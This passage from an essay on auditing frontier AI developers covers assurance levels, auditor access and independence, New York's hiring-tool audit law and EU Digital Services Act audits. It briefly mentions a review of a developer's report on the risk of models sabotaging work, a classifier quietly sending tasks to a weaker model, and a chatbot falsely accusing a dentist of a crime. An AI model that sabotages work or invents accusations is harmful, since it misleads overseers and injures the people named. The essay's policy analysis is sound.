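The two highest levels are not yet feasible, partly because it is hard to prove that an auditor has seen everything relevant. An auditor can check every document in a folder without learning that another folder exists. Small actions can also have large consequences. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or turn off a safety feature with a minor change. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and technical methods for proving how a company used its chips, but those methods need more research.

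Trade secrets are another obstacle. Weights and training methods are very valuable, and an auditor may also work for a competitor. For levels 1 and 2, familiar precautions should be enough. Auditors can work at the company's offices on its computers, sign confidentiality agreements and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify refusing auditors controlled access.

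At the higher levels, auditors would need to see almost everything for years. A developer could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, to show that a model has a certain property while keeping its weights secret. The calculations are still too demanding for practical use at this scale. Researchers have also run confidential tests inside protected hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon, though they called both dates uncertain.

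Levels 3 and 4 also require constant monitoring, but any audit can go out of date. An auditor who compared only Fable 5's weights in July 2026 would have missed the classifier that was sending some tasks to a weaker model. The proposal would require more frequent checks on things that change faster: a review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change within hours. A certificate would lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

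It is difficult to decide how large a change should cancel a developer's certificate. If every new filter rule cancelled it, the developer would have a reason not to fix a weak filter. If only a new model cancelled it, the developer could remove half its safeguards and stay certified. A sensible compromise would let developers tighten safeguards freely but require a quick review whenever they loosen them.

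### What outside assessors have been able to see

Current practice is much closer to level 1 than to level 3. According to the survey by Brundage and colleagues, which runs to December 2025, most outside assessors had the same access to models as ordinary users. A few could test a model before launch, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days. Assessors hardly ever saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about training. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

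Some assessors had better access. The British and American government institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. It read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The paper counts this review among the first level 1 audits. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, outside reviewers commented on drafts of the company's risk assessment.

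The Hugging Face investigation examined the agents' reasoning in more depth but did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. In all these cases, the developer decided what outsiders could examine. An assessor who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model, even if no one at the company threatens it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more limited view of third-party assessment, and by the end of 2025 it had published only an initial statement of best practices. There are good arguments for keeping assessments narrow. To find out whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, a few biologists with good access to it may be faster than a team auditing the whole company, and may put trade secrets at less risk. But the biologists can't tell whether managers would delay the launch after a bad result, so narrow assessments should supply evidence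 for company audits rather than replace them.

There are also too few experts to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluations. One audit may need specialists in hacking, biology, machine learning and corporate management, and many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would examine. The proposal would let academics and recent company employees work on parts of an audit under an independent lead auditor. That seems reasonable while there are only about five leading developers, but a law that immediately required level 2 audits of every company using AI would mostly produce bad audits.

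### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are the usual examples. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York law, also cites research on air pollution in which both companies and their outside auditors supplied false data. Making the fee independent of the audit's result helps, but auditors may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

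Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, make them disclose financial ties, and require a waiting period when people move between auditing firms and developers. They also want to limit how much an auditing firm depends on any one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That cap would be hard to meet with only about five leading developers, because a firm that earned equal amounts from all five and had no other clients would get 20% of its revenue from each.

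A better solution is to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an audit underestimates a risk. But insurers care mainly about losses their policies cover, and might give little attention to a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. The paper recommends no particular model because there is little evidence comparing them, but it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

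They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit organisation whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditing firms, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also give a second team the same access as the first to see whether both reached the same conclusion. This check would be especially valuable because outsiders cannot tell from a short public summary whether an audit was careful.

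The new body could become too close to the industry as well, so the proposal calls for a substantial share of its board to come from outside AI companies and auditing firms. Creating the body might also take years. Until then, the proposal suggests that companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for independent reviews of audit quality, although money from AI companies would bring back part of the original problem.

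### New York's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to create a market for audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audits compare how often candidates from different groups succeed. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

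*Null Compliance* examined whether employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. Only 18 employers had published an audit report, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both.

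The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and the employer decides whether it does. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

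Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, possibly because employers with bad results kept them private. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer removed a report that contained two low ratios. Publishing such a report could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, which could cost the employer much more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

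Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Missing information was the bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Under the most extreme assumptions about these applicants' race and sex, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they resembled the applicants whose race and sex were known, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

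Some auditors followed the rules without learning much about the tool. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. Another auditor awarded "passes" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom is useful to a good auditor but also allows audits that examine very little.

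In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

A law on frontier audits could avoid several of these mistakes. It could use a public threshold to decide which companies it covers, send every full report to a regulator, and keep all public summaries on one website. It should also require companies to respond to serious findings. Box-ticking would be harder to prevent because developers can prepare for any fixed list of tests. Auditors therefore need some secret tests and the right to investigate problems outside the original plan.

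### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with coverage because the European Commission designates the services that need an audit. The companies pay for the audits, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain why if they cannot assess something.

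An auditor's hardest task is to judge whether a company's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The auditor can easily check that a risk report exists or that a complaint form works. To judge effectiveness, the auditor must decide how much fraud, for example, a social network should have prevented, which the Act does not specify.

Regulators still need to investigate companies that are audited every year. Meta, for example, was subject to yearly audits during much of the period covered by the Commission's case about scam advertisements. Audits are most useful when the regulator follows up on the findings. ChatGPT's first audit under the Act will be harder because the auditor will also have to decide how much of the chatbot is part of the search engine that the Commission designated.

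### Should passing an audit reduce liability?

A company that pays for a serious audit may reasonably want a legal benefit. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can document reasonable care before anything goes wrong, so courts don't have to reconstruct it years later. A legal benefit could also persuade companies to accept deeper audits. In New York, employers who published an honest report exposed themselves to lawsuits and got little in return, and some apparently chose not to publish.

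But full protection could make companies less careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages for cyberattacks that its model makes possible. Safety work costing $4 million would halve those damages, so it would be worth doing. If passing a $500,000 level 1 audit removed the liability, the developer would save more by buying the audit and skipping the work, unless the auditor required the work. Victims would lose their compensation and suffer more attacks.

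A favourable audit should therefore count as evidence of care but not decide the case. Its weight should depend on which risk and version were audited, and at what assurance level. An audit of cyber misuse doesn't show whether the provider took care to avoid inventing the dentist's conviction, just as the state filing in Hangzhou proved little about facts on college campuses. A level 1 audit is weak evidence against a claim that the company hid test results, because auditors at that level largely trust what the company tells them.

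A developer that relies on an audit in court should have to disclose the full report to the other side, with a judge protecting any trade secrets, because a public summary may leave out recommendations that the company ignored. For example, if auditors warned in March that a chatbot was inventing crimes, and in June it falsely accused a dentist of one, the full report would help the dentist's case more than the provider's.

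Lawmakers could still reward good audits by reducing fines or ruling out punitive damages, without changing compensation for victims. The Chinese scholars' draft law does something similar for companies with effective compliance systems. Brundage and colleagues take no general position on liability shields, but think the case for them is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented. They warn that giving companies a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

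Auditors may need some protection from lawsuits. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit could not pay for a billion-dollar accident, and a developer might sue it over an unfavourable report that lowers the developer's share price. Firms might therefore refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. The proposal would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims still had someone to sue. Keeping the developer liable would usually meet that condition, but not if the accident bankrupted the developer.
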